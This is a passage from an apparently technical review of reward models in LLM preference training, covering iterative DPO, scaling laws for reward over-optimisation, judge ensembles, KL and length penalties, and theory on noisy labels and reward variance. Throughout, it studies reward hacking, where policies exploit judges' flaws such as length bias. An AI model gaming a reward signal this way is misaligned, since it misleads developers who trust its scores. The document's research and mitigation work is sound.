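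They trained both kinds of judge from three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on three preference datasets. On new pairs from the same dataset, the two kinds were practically equal, with the explicit judge more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in 95%. The implicit judges' accuracy was lower by 3% on average and 7% at most. The implicit judges also did worse when only the prompts changed, and when the prompts stayed the same but the answers came from a different model. Some of those answers came from the policy that Dong and colleagues had trained with iterative DPO, and a judge faces this kind of change in answers after a few rounds.

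Lin and colleagues then used both kinds of judge in iterative DPO with a 2B Gemma model. The figures are length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, in per cent.

| Judge | Untrained | After offline DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

Training with the explicit judge added 3.8 points over the two rounds, compared with 1.0 for the implicit judge. A gap of 2.7 points on 805 prompts could still be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the accuracy results. A test on familiar data would not have favoured either judge.

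In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) repeated the comparison using a 7B reward model as the gold reference, both to label the training pairs and to score the finished policies. Their explicit judge estimated the gold reference's preferences more closely than the implicit one, and was better at finding the best and worst of up to 16 new answers. They think the implicit judge is too flexible, because it could memorise randomly flipped training labels and the explicit judge could not. An explicit judge scores each answer with one number from a single small layer, whereas an implicit judge adds up a probability ratio for every token, which gives it many more ways to fit noise.

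The paper's remedy is to train the policy offline on the explicit judge's probabilities as well as the original labels. If the judge gives the labelled answer a 70% chance of being better, and the two sources have equal weight, the policy's target is 85% instead of 100%. With a 2.8B policy, this raised the average win rate from 63.3% for plain DPO to 68.0%. The paper calls this comparable to iterative DPO, which reached 72.7% but took 2.67 hours to train instead of 1.55.

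They also measured the effect of bad labels. The table shows the policy's win rate, as scored by the gold reference, averaged over comparisons with the starting model's answers and with the dataset's preferred answers.

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 40.9 | 44.2 | 54.4 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 11.3 |

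When 30% of the judge's training labels were wrong, the policy still improved in every round and ended up beating offline DPO on the same labels. With 45% wrong, the policy got worse each round and ended up losing to its starting model in 83% of comparisons. Offline DPO on those labels barely changed the policy, which won 52% of comparisons against the starting model. Purely random mistakes by the judge should have had a similarly small effect, so the judge had probably learned a consistent wrong preference from the noise, and each round of training strengthened that preference in the policy.

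## Over-optimisation: when the judge's score rises and quality falls

The policy that lost 83% of comparisons with its own starting model was optimised against a judge trained on almost random labels. Training against a much better judge can cause the same kind of decline if it goes on long enough. At first, the easiest way for a policy to score higher is to write better answers. Later, more and more of the remaining gains in score come from answers that the judge mistakenly rates too highly.

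Working at OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They found that with a larger judge, quality peaks higher before it declines.

### The gold-reference method

Tracking a policy's quality throughout training takes far more human ratings than most researchers can afford, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reference instead of human raters. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy from the GPT-3 family wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold reference labelled 100,000 pairs. They trained judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels.

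The judges' sizes span a thousandfold range, compared with a factor of 23 in Raychev and colleagues' story experiment. The judges all have the GPT-3 architecture and the same training labels, so size is nearly the only difference between them.

Each judge then faced two kinds of optimisation: best-of-n sampling from the untrained policy, and reinforcement learning with PPO, here without a KL penalty. To track how far each method has moved from the starting policy, the researchers use d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n it follows directly from n:

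KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

Picking the best of 10 answers gives d = 1.2, the best of 1,000 gives 2.4, and the best of 60,000, the largest number in the experiment, gives 3.2.

One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a judge of only 12 million parameters. Given 10 answers, the judge picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23. Given 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90. The gold reference scored the sponge at 0.48 and the tornado at −0.34. Given 30,000, the judge picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold reference scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold reference makes mistakes too, and the experiment can't detect the harm they cause.

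### Two curves for quality

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score R follows a simple curve for each method:

Best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the judge's faults reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

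The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / (2β), where R = α² / (4β). The table shows this peak for α = 1 and two invented values of β.

| d | R with β = 0.1 | R with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 2.50 (peak) | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 5.00 (peak) |
| 15 | −7.50 | 3.75 |

Halving β moves the peak from d = 5 to d = 10 and doubles its height from 2.5 to 5. These distances are only for illustration, since reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers to each prompt.

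The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is R = β · d, so its peak is far more sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 20 and raises R there from 1.4 to 5.0. The formula breaks down near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, and Gao and colleagues found no better formula without this problem.

### What changed with judge size

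In both curves, β fell smoothly as the judge grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted judges of every size.

If α is constant, a larger judge helps little early in training and a lot later. With the same two invented values of β, the better judge gives 1.7 at d = 2 and the worse one gives 1.3. At d = 6, they give 3.3 and 0.6. This could be one reason why judge size mattered less in the three-round experiment with 2B and 8B judges than in the online runs of Raychev and colleagues. Neither study reports its results in terms of d, so this is a guess.

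Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike any in the judge's training data, because well-behaved random noise would not explain it. If the judge's scores were the gold scores plus such noise, selecting on them would waste some effort, but the gold score would keep rising. They read the drop in β as a sign that larger judges are more robust on answers unlike their training data.

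A larger judge needs enough data to show this advantage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but four passes over the same data didn't help. Weak evidence also suggested that two judges with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data. If so, using a larger judge is just one way to get a lower loss. This may hold only for similar judges trained on the same source, since accuracy predicted much less when researchers compared judges from different developers.

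### Policy size

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger one exploited the judge's faults sooner, although a stronger policy might be expected to. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between the judge's score and the gold score. Repeating the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter judge gave similar results.

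In the story experiment, larger policies peaked at earlier training steps. Measuring training in steps rather than KL divergence doesn't explain the conflict, because the 6B policy had moved less far than the 1.2B policy at the same step. The two studies also used different kinds of judge and training methods. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### The same decline without a separate judge

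Offline DPO trains the policy directly on a fixed set of labelled pairs, so the policy has no judge to exploit, but quality still rises and then falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used 92,000 labelled pairs to train open Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They tested three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), three losses and seven values of β, which controls how closely the policy stays to its starting model. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

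The three losses differ in what happens once the policy separates a pair clearly. Let z be β times the gap between the log ratios of the preferred and the rejected answer:

- DPO: −log σ(z)
- SLiC: max(0, 1 − z)
- IPO: (z − 1)²

At z = 3, DPO still pushes the two answers slightly further apart, SLiC has stopped, and IPO pulls them back together.

With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate rose with KL divergence from the starting model up to a point and then fell. When β allowed a large KL divergence, the policies performed best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse over the rest of a single pass. IPO kept the policies closer to the starting model and over-optimised less than DPO and SLiC, which performed similarly to each other.

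With the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from its starting point than the 6.9B model and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimising, and with IPO it did so little or not at all.

This result fits Gao and colleagues' finding about judge size, even though it seems to contradict the finding that policy size doesn't matter. In DPO, the policy also acts as an implicit judge, as in the experiments of Lin and colleagues, so a larger policy comes with a larger judge. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two roles.

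The reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. The best-of-n form, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. Rafailov and colleagues used 256 prompts for each evaluation, so a single win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The rise and fall in win rate is credible because it appears under so many settings, but these data can't determine the exact shape of the curve.

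Part of the explanation is that the labelled pairs leave most of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give a tiny example with three possible answers and two labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest when the first two answers are equally likely. This is true of a policy that gives each a probability of one half, but also of one that always writes the third answer, which does not appear in the data. In a small simulation with a single labelled pair, training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

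They also found that, among policies of the same size, the implicit judge's accuracy on labelled pairs had no visible relationship to the policy's win rate, which adds to the doubts about static accuracy.

### Fresh labels in every round

In most of the published iterative runs, the judge stays frozen while the policy changes. The alternative is to collect new labels on the current policy's answers and retrain the judge before each round. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and each new judge is as good for its round as the first judge was at the start, the final score rises by

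β · d · log k

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 6, a single round ends at R = 0.6, well past its peak. Three rounds of d = 2 each gain 1.3, for a total of 3.9. The calculation assumes that distances add up and must fail for very short rounds. It also depends entirely on retraining the judge between rounds, because splitting a run into rounds with a frozen judge gives the policy fresh answers to learn from but doesn't correct the judge's faults.

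In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining the judge over four rounds. In each round, a Pythia policy with 410 million parameters wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reference with 7 billion parameters labelled them. A new judge with 70 million parameters learned from the labels, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. Most settings used eight random seeds, many more than the other experiments on judges.

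In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base model stayed above zero even at that divergence. The gap between the judge's score and the gold score narrowed with each round. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth whatever the researchers changed.

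They varied three parts of the procedure:

- **Training data for the judge.** Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the latest labels was worse but still far better than a single round.
- **Combining judges.** Averaging the scores or the weights of the judges from successive rounds gave no clear improvement over using the latest judge.
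- **The policy's starting point.** Restarting from the base model each round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier over-optimisation, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four.

Pooling the labels mixes two effects, because the fourth judge has four times as much data as the first and also has labels on more recent answers. The runs that use only the latest labels keep the amount of data constant, so their improvement must come from labelling the current policy's answers. Both effects may look larger here than they would elsewhere, because 1,000 comparisons is fewer than Gao and colleagues' judges needed to become useful.

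Restarting discards everything the policy has learned, so progress carries over between rounds only through the judge. A compromise is to start each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights. Results with this method improved steadily over the four rounds, but the worst seeds still did badly, and it never matched restarting.

Wolf and colleagues also tried a judge with 160 million parameters. It produced better policies than the 70-million-parameter judge under every procedure and helped most with the weaker procedures, so the other choices mattered less. By the fourth round, for example, combining the larger judges from several rounds worked almost as well as pooling the data.

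These results suggest that SPPO as Wu and colleagues ran it should be fragile, because it keeps a frozen 0.4B judge and starts each round from the latest policy. It still improved over three rounds, probably because each round was far shorter than 6,000 steps of online PPO.

### Updating the judge without new labels

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) update an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry judge without fresh human labels, which are expensive. They first train Llama-3-8B-Instruct by DPO on the judge's labels. They then have the old and new policies answer the same prompts, and train the judge on the paired answers, with the new policy's answer labelled as the better one. The updated judge labels the data for a second round of DPO.

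The researchers use two filters as safeguards. They carry forward the policy checkpoint whose answers the judge most often scores above the previous policy's, and they discard pairs in which the judge scores the old answer much higher than the new one.

| Method | Round | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 23.1 | 23.1 | 1,899 | 20.6 |
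| SPPO | 1 | 39.4 | 39.5 | 2,021 | 30.6 |
| SPPO | 2 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 2,396 | 34.4 |
| SPPO | 3 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 2,128 | 33.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 1 | 33.6 | 33.8 | 1,989 | 30.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 2 | 43.4 | 42.3 | 1,961 | 33.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 3 | 47.2 | 48.7 | 1,930 | 34.7 |
| Mutual-Taught | 1 | 38.4 | 37.3 | 1,943 | 33.9 |
| Mutual-Taught | 2 | 54.1 | 55.9 | 2,177 | 38.4 |

Mutual-Taught's final length-controlled win rate was 6.9 points higher than iterative DPO's, with one fewer round of policy training. Shi and colleagues credit the updated judge, but that can't explain the 4.8-point lead Mutual-Taught already had after round one, when it still used the original judge. The selection of checkpoints may explain that part.

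A fairer estimate compares the gains from round one to round two, which were 15.7 points for Mutual-Taught and 9.8 for iterative DPO. The new judge could have contributed the difference of about 6 points. The answers also became longer, which probably inflated the Arena-Hard score a little.

Mutual-Taught's weak point is its assumption that the new policy's answers are better, which fails under over-optimisation. If the policy has learned to exploit a flaw in the judge, the new training pairs teach the judge to prefer answers that exploit it, and neither filter can catch this because both rely on the same judge. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, the labels came from outside the loop and could correct the judge. Mutual-Taught therefore needs a judge that is still mostly right when the update happens. One update after one round of DPO probably meets that condition, but ten might not.

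### Warning signs

Outside an experiment, developers have no gold reference to check against, and the judge's score keeps rising whether or not the policy improves, so they have to look for other signs of over-optimisation.

Length is the easiest warning sign to track. In the second round of the SPPO run above, average length grew by 19% and the raw win rate rose by 4.9 points, but the length-controlled win rate rose by only 1.6 points. In the comparison of 2B and 8B judges, the largest third-round decline also came with a jump in length. Tracking length can miss other problems, such as the opening line that nearly all of one policy's stories shared. Counting distinct opening lines in a few hundred answers would have revealed this with almost no effort.

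A second benchmark helps most when it measures something the judge doesn't directly reward, as GSM8K did for the Starling rounds. By contrast, the SPPO run's drop on Arena-Hard in round three, from 34.4 to 33.6, is small enough to be chance, so it shows only that the 5.4-point gain on AlpacaEval didn't carry over.

Another sign of over-optimisation is growing disagreement among judges that differ only in their random seeds. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on the average score of five such judges. During training, the variance between the judges' scores grew to almost three times its initial value. The judges disagreed more about the answers the policy learned to write than about ordinary answers. Measuring disagreement needs no labels, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the judges share.

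Whichever sign of over-optimisation a developer uses, they also need saved checkpoints. Policies in the story experiment fell so far from their peaks that going back to an earlier checkpoint can recover more quality than many changes of judge would add.

### Several small judges or one larger one

Coste and colleagues also trained policies on the combined scores of the five judges, and found that the way of combining them matters. Averaging still lets one faulty judge mislead the policy. Taking the lowest of the five scores prevents this as long as at least one judge isn't fooled. A third option subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, so that answers on which the judges disagree lose points. Invented scores for two answers make the difference clear:

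| | Scores from five judges | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer that fools one judge | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The average favours the wrong answer and the other two methods favour the right one.

The experiments used a 1.4B policy, a 7B gold reference and judges of 7M, 44M and 1.3B parameters. In some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. With 44M judges and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the ensemble's final gold score was about 30% higher than the average for its members used alone. With noisy labels it was about 75% higher. The two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation in this range, while plain averaging did when the labels were noisy.

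With PPO, the ensembles reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single judge, preventing over-optimisation required a penalty of 0.2, which also reduced quality considerably.

Five 44-million-parameter judges have 220 million parameters in total, about a sixth of the single 1.3B judge. Coste and colleagues argue that an ensemble takes less computation, because fine-tuning five copies of an existing model requires far less than pretraining a larger one. This argument is weaker now than in 2023 because open model families offer many sizes ready to use. For a developer today, most of the computation goes into running the judges, and five 8B judges need more than one 32B judge. The experiments don't show which of those two would train the better policy. They do show that cautious methods add to the benefit of a larger judge, since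 these methods still improved results with 1.3B judges, which were nearly as large as the policy.

The ensembles' members start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same data, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues cite a later study by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) with a less favourable conclusion in its title, that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". A larger judge could avoid some of the shared mistakes because it starts from a different and usually better pretrained model.

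### KL limits

Most recipes include some form of KL penalty to protect against over-optimisation. In the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the judge's score at a given KL divergence but made no measurable difference to the gold score. It also made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, much as ending the run early would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

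On this evidence, a KL limit prevents the decline in quality but doesn't raise the peak. It is still useful, because without a gold reference nobody knows where the peak is. With Coste and colleagues' single judge, the penalty that made training safe also held back the useful part of it. A better judge makes a weaker penalty safe, which is why Ivison and colleagues used a lower one with their 70B judge.

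When the reference model is replaced every round, as in SPPO, a KL limit only delays over-optimisation. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, policies that continued from the previous round began later rounds with an already large KL divergence.

### Length penalties and milder pairs

A length penalty removes one way of exploiting a judge. Rafailov and colleagues added one to DPO with the 2.8B model. The policy scored better after a correction for length, but its win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may have been worse than without the penalty. Under a tight KL limit, the penalised policy did worse than the ordinary one. The length penalty in the Starling run had similarly mixed results.

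Length may be the first feature a weak model learns to exploit because it is easy to learn. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length alone predicted the policy's implicit reward for it. The link was much stronger for the 1B model than for the two larger ones, and stronger under tight KL limits. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL limit relies on the simplest feature available. If that also holds for separate judges, a larger judge would reduce the length bias itself, while a length penalty would only mask it. The stable answer lengths with the 72B judge in *Nemotron-Cascade* are consistent with this.

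Another option is to choose less extreme training pairs. Frick and colleagues did this by rejecting an answer of random rank. The best-of-n formula gives a rough measure of how strongly a recipe selects for the answers the judge scores highest. Taking the best of 5 corresponds to d = 0.9, the best of 16 to 1.4 and the best of 64 to 1.8. Generating more answers per prompt therefore increases the influence of both the judge's good decisions and its mistakes, so it may be safer to generate fewer when the judge is weak. The measure is rough because DPO doesn't train the policy to copy the selected answers exactly, and because the rejected answer matters too.

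### More labels for the judge

The remaining remedy is to train the judge on more comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures how much this helps with current models. The gold reference is a 70B reward model from NVIDIA's Nemotron series, and the judges are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4B Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 labelled pairs. For each judge, the researchers found the n at which best-of-n sampling reached its highest gold score and recorded that score.

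The peak grew with the number of comparisons M roughly as

a + b · √(log M)

This curve rises very slowly. About half of the gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by 10,000. Gaining as much again would take more than a billion comparisons.

The fit was good for all three judge sizes, and stayed good for the two smaller ones when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the 0.6B judge, a curve in log M without the square root fitted equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than the curve's exact form. The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, starting from only two in the smallest dataset, so some of the early gain must come from training on more kinds of question.

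Aouad and colleagues fitted each judge size separately, so the curve shows the gain from adding data for a given judge, not the gain from using a larger one. They also selected among answers from a fixed policy and did not train a policy. In a real run, new labels can cover the current policy's answers, so 1,000 well-chosen comparisons may help more than the curve suggests, as the rounds of Wolf and colleagues indicate. Aouad and colleagues also prove that the gain any policy can get from M comparisons has an upper bound of the same slow-growing form as the curve.

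## What theory says about accurate and inaccurate judges

Theory can help estimate how much the policy should gain from a given rise in the judge's accuracy. The simplest calculation assumes the judge makes mistakes at random.

### Random mistakes

Suppose a judge labels each pair correctly with probability a, whatever the two answers contain. If a correct label pushes the policy by an amount g, a wrong label pushes it by −g, and the average push is

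a · g + (1 − a) · (−g) = (2a − 1) · g

A judge with accuracy a scales the average training signal by 2a − 1. This factor is 0 for a judge that guesses at random (a = 0.5), 0.5 at 75% accuracy and 0.8 at 90%.

The scatter in an average of n labels shrinks as 1/√n, so the number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/(2a − 1)², where a is the judge's accuracy. Raising accuracy from 75% to 90% cuts the labels needed by a factor of (0.8 / 0.5)² ≈ 2.6. This assumes that individual labels from both judges have equal scatter, which is roughly right when most of the scatter comes from differences between pairs.

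Under DPO, correct and wrong labels produce gradients of equal size only at the start of training. The average gradient is proportional to a − σ(z), where a is the judge's accuracy and z is β times the gap between the log ratios of the better and the worse answer. It reaches zero when σ(z) = a, at z = 1.1 for the 75% judge and z = 2.2 for the 90% judge. With random errors, the policy still learns to favour the better answer, but by a smaller margin.

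Zhang and colleagues' 2B and 8B Bradley-Terry judges scored 74.85 and 90.56 on RewardBench, almost exactly the accuracies in this example. If they were as accurate on the policy's own answers as on RewardBench, using the larger judge would be equivalent to having about 2.7 times as many labels from the smaller one. A policy that already trains on plenty of labels might gain little from the larger judge.

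Errors in the test labels can make the difference in accuracy between two judges look smaller than it is. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. If exactly a quarter were wrong at random, a perfect judge would agree with only 75% of them. The 0.5B and 7B Qwen judges of Afzali and colleagues agreed with 63.2% and 67.2% of the helpfulness labels, which would correspond to true accuracies of about 76% and 84%. The gap would double from 4 to about 8 percentage points, but the larger judge would reduce the number of labels needed by the same factor, 1.7, with either pair of figures.

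Im and Li prove a related result for DPO, IPO and SLiC. They study how often the trained policy ranks a new pair correctly, judged by how training changes the two answers' probabilities. When the data are hard to separate, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the share of flipped labels. Since ε = 1 − a, this is the same dependence on accuracy as above. When the data form tight, well-separated clusters, the error stays near zero until ε is close to one half.

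The proof rests on strong assumptions:

- Each label flips independently of the others.
- The model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters, with opposite preferences.
- The dataset is fixed, and training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

Im and Li add that if some pairs are more error-prone than others, the average error rate can be used as ε. This does not work when the error rate depends on something the policy can learn, such as length.

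Im and Li also fine-tuned Llama models on statements about an AI's wishes and attitudes, flipping up to half of the labels. Llama-3.2-3B tolerated fewer flipped labels than Llama-3.1-8B, and its representations of the two kinds of statement were closer together. A judge trained on inconsistent human labels has a similar task, so a larger judge might also be more robust to them. But Hou and colleagues suspected that their larger judge had fitted the noise in its chat labels. Im and Li's experiment doesn't settle this, because they varied the model being trained by DPO and had no separate judge.

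### Mistakes that repeat

Errors that favour one kind of answer behave differently from random errors. Imagine two hypothetical judges that are each right on 80% of pairs, where the longer answer is better in half of the pairs. The judge with random errors is right 80% of the time whether the better answer is longer or shorter. The length-biased judge is always right when the better answer is longer, but only 60% of the time when it is shorter.

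| | Random judge | Length-biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average push towards better answers | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average push towards longer answers | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Typical chance error in the length push, 100 labels | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Typical chance error in the length push, 10,000 labels | 0.01 | 0.01 |

As the number of labels grows, the random judge's push towards length approaches zero, while the biased judge's approaches 0.40. With the biased judge, extra labels therefore only train the policy to write longer answers more reliably.

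Suppose a larger judge has a milder form of the same bias and is right 80% of the time when the better answer is shorter. Its overall accuracy is 90%, its push towards better answers is 0.80 and its push towards longer ones is 0.20. By the random-error calculation, this improvement is equivalent to having (0.8 / 0.6)², or about 1.8, times as many labels. That undervalues the larger judge, because no number of labels from the smaller judge would halve the push towards length. If the larger judge instead kept the full bias and improved only elsewhere, its accuracy score would exaggerate the benefit.

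### Correct rankings with almost equal scores

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a judge's scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this matters for policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which train on the scores themselves. Its central quantity is reward variance, the variance of the judge's scores over the answers the policy is likely to write. When reward variance is low, the policy improves slowly even if the judge ranks every answer correctly.

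A policy with only three possible answers illustrates why. In the simplest model, each answer has its own adjustable number, and the gradient for that number is the answer's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average. The figures in this example are invented.

| Answer | True quality | Probability | Score, accurate judge | Push | Score, inaccurate judge | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
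| Good | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | +0.015 | 1.00 | +0.495 |
| Mediocre | 0 | 0.49 | 0.98 | +0.005 | −1.00 | −0.495 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 0.01 | −1.00 | −0.020 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The accurate judge ranks all three answers correctly, but nearly all of its score range separates gibberish, which the policy almost never writes, from the other two answers. The inaccurate judge ranks gibberish above the mediocre answer but gives the two likely answers clearly different scores. Its reward variance is 0.99, compared with 0.04 for the accurate judge, and training with it at first raises the policy's true quality about 80 times as fast.

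The best judge depends on the policy. The ranking of the two judges reverses for a weaker policy that writes the good answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 49% and gibberish 50%. The accurate judge now separates the two likely answers, so the policy improves quickly. The inaccurate judge makes gibberish more likely, which lowers quality.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly, so the policy can't quickly leave the flat region. The result covers ordinary language models, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Their proofs that a less accurate judge can lead to faster improvement, and that different policies need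 different judges, share these assumptions and also require the simplified kind of policy in the example.

### Experiments on reward variance

To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy on UltraFeedback prompts, using ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reference. Five of the judges differed in the share of their training prompts that were paired with the policy's own answers. Another judge used the gold reference's scores, compressed into a narrower range without changing the rankings.

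| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold reference, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold reference | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The squeezed judge raised the gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate judges did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, the gold score rose more slowly even when training directly on the gold reference than with one of the imperfect judges. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under imperfect judges and sometimes fell.

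After one pass, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of answer. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. However, among the five ordinary judges, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together, so either could explain why one of them trained a better policy than another. Only the gold reference and its squeezed copy depart from this pattern. The experiment confirms that low variance can outweigh perfect accuracy, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens with judges used in practice.

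Razin and colleagues also tested four public judges with 2 to 8 billion parameters on several Pythia and Llama policies. The judge that produced the highest gold score varied by policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most. But high variance is useful only when the judge is accurate enough, and RM-Gemma-2B was too inaccurate for the gold score to rise accordingly.

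Multiplying all of a judge's scores by a constant raises the reward variance but doesn't solve the problem, because it also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient. The researchers put all judges on a common scale before comparing them, and in preliminary tests rescaling didn't change the trends. The theory doesn't link reward variance to a judge's size.

### How far this applies to DPO

Ordinary DPO uses only which answer the judge ranks higher, not the size of the margin. In the three-answer example, the accurate judge scores the good answer 0.02 above the mediocre one, and DPO would train on that pair the same way if the margin were 2. A judge that ranks answers correctly but gives them similar scores therefore doesn't weaken the DPO gradient.

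SPPO and GPO do depend on the margin. If the policy had written only the good and the mediocre answers, SPPO's target for the good one would be about +2.5 with the accurate judge and +190 with the inaccurate one. The online DPO of Raychev and colleagues may depend partly on the margin, because a generative judge that can barely tell two stories apart is likely to change its verdict when their order changes, and the trainer then discards the pair.

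Razin and colleagues leave DPO-type methods to future work. They prove that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, which, like DPO, uses only the judge's ranking of responses. No such proof exists for DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward, so a theorem about how fast reward rises doesn't automatically apply to DPO.

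In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) try to extend the argument. They define a prompt's preference variance as the variance, over pairs of the policy's answers, in the probability that one answer beats the other. They derive an upper limit on the prompt's DPO gradient that is proportional to the cube root of this variance.

However, these probabilities come from the policy's own implicit preferences. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every probability is one half and the preference variance is zero. The limit would then require a zero gradient, yet DPO learns from its first labelled pair. A second version of the limit uses an external judge's scores and adds error terms, but one of these terms measures the disagreement between the judge and the policy's implicit preferences. At the start of training,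 that term is as large as the judge's scores. So neither version shows that a flat judge gives DPO a weak gradient.

The experiments are still useful for choosing prompts. Guo and colleagues used an 8B judge to estimate each prompt's preference variance, then trained separate policies on the higher- and lower-variance halves. Each pair consisted of the answers the judge scored highest and lowest. The figures are length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, in per cent.

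| Policy | Prompts | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

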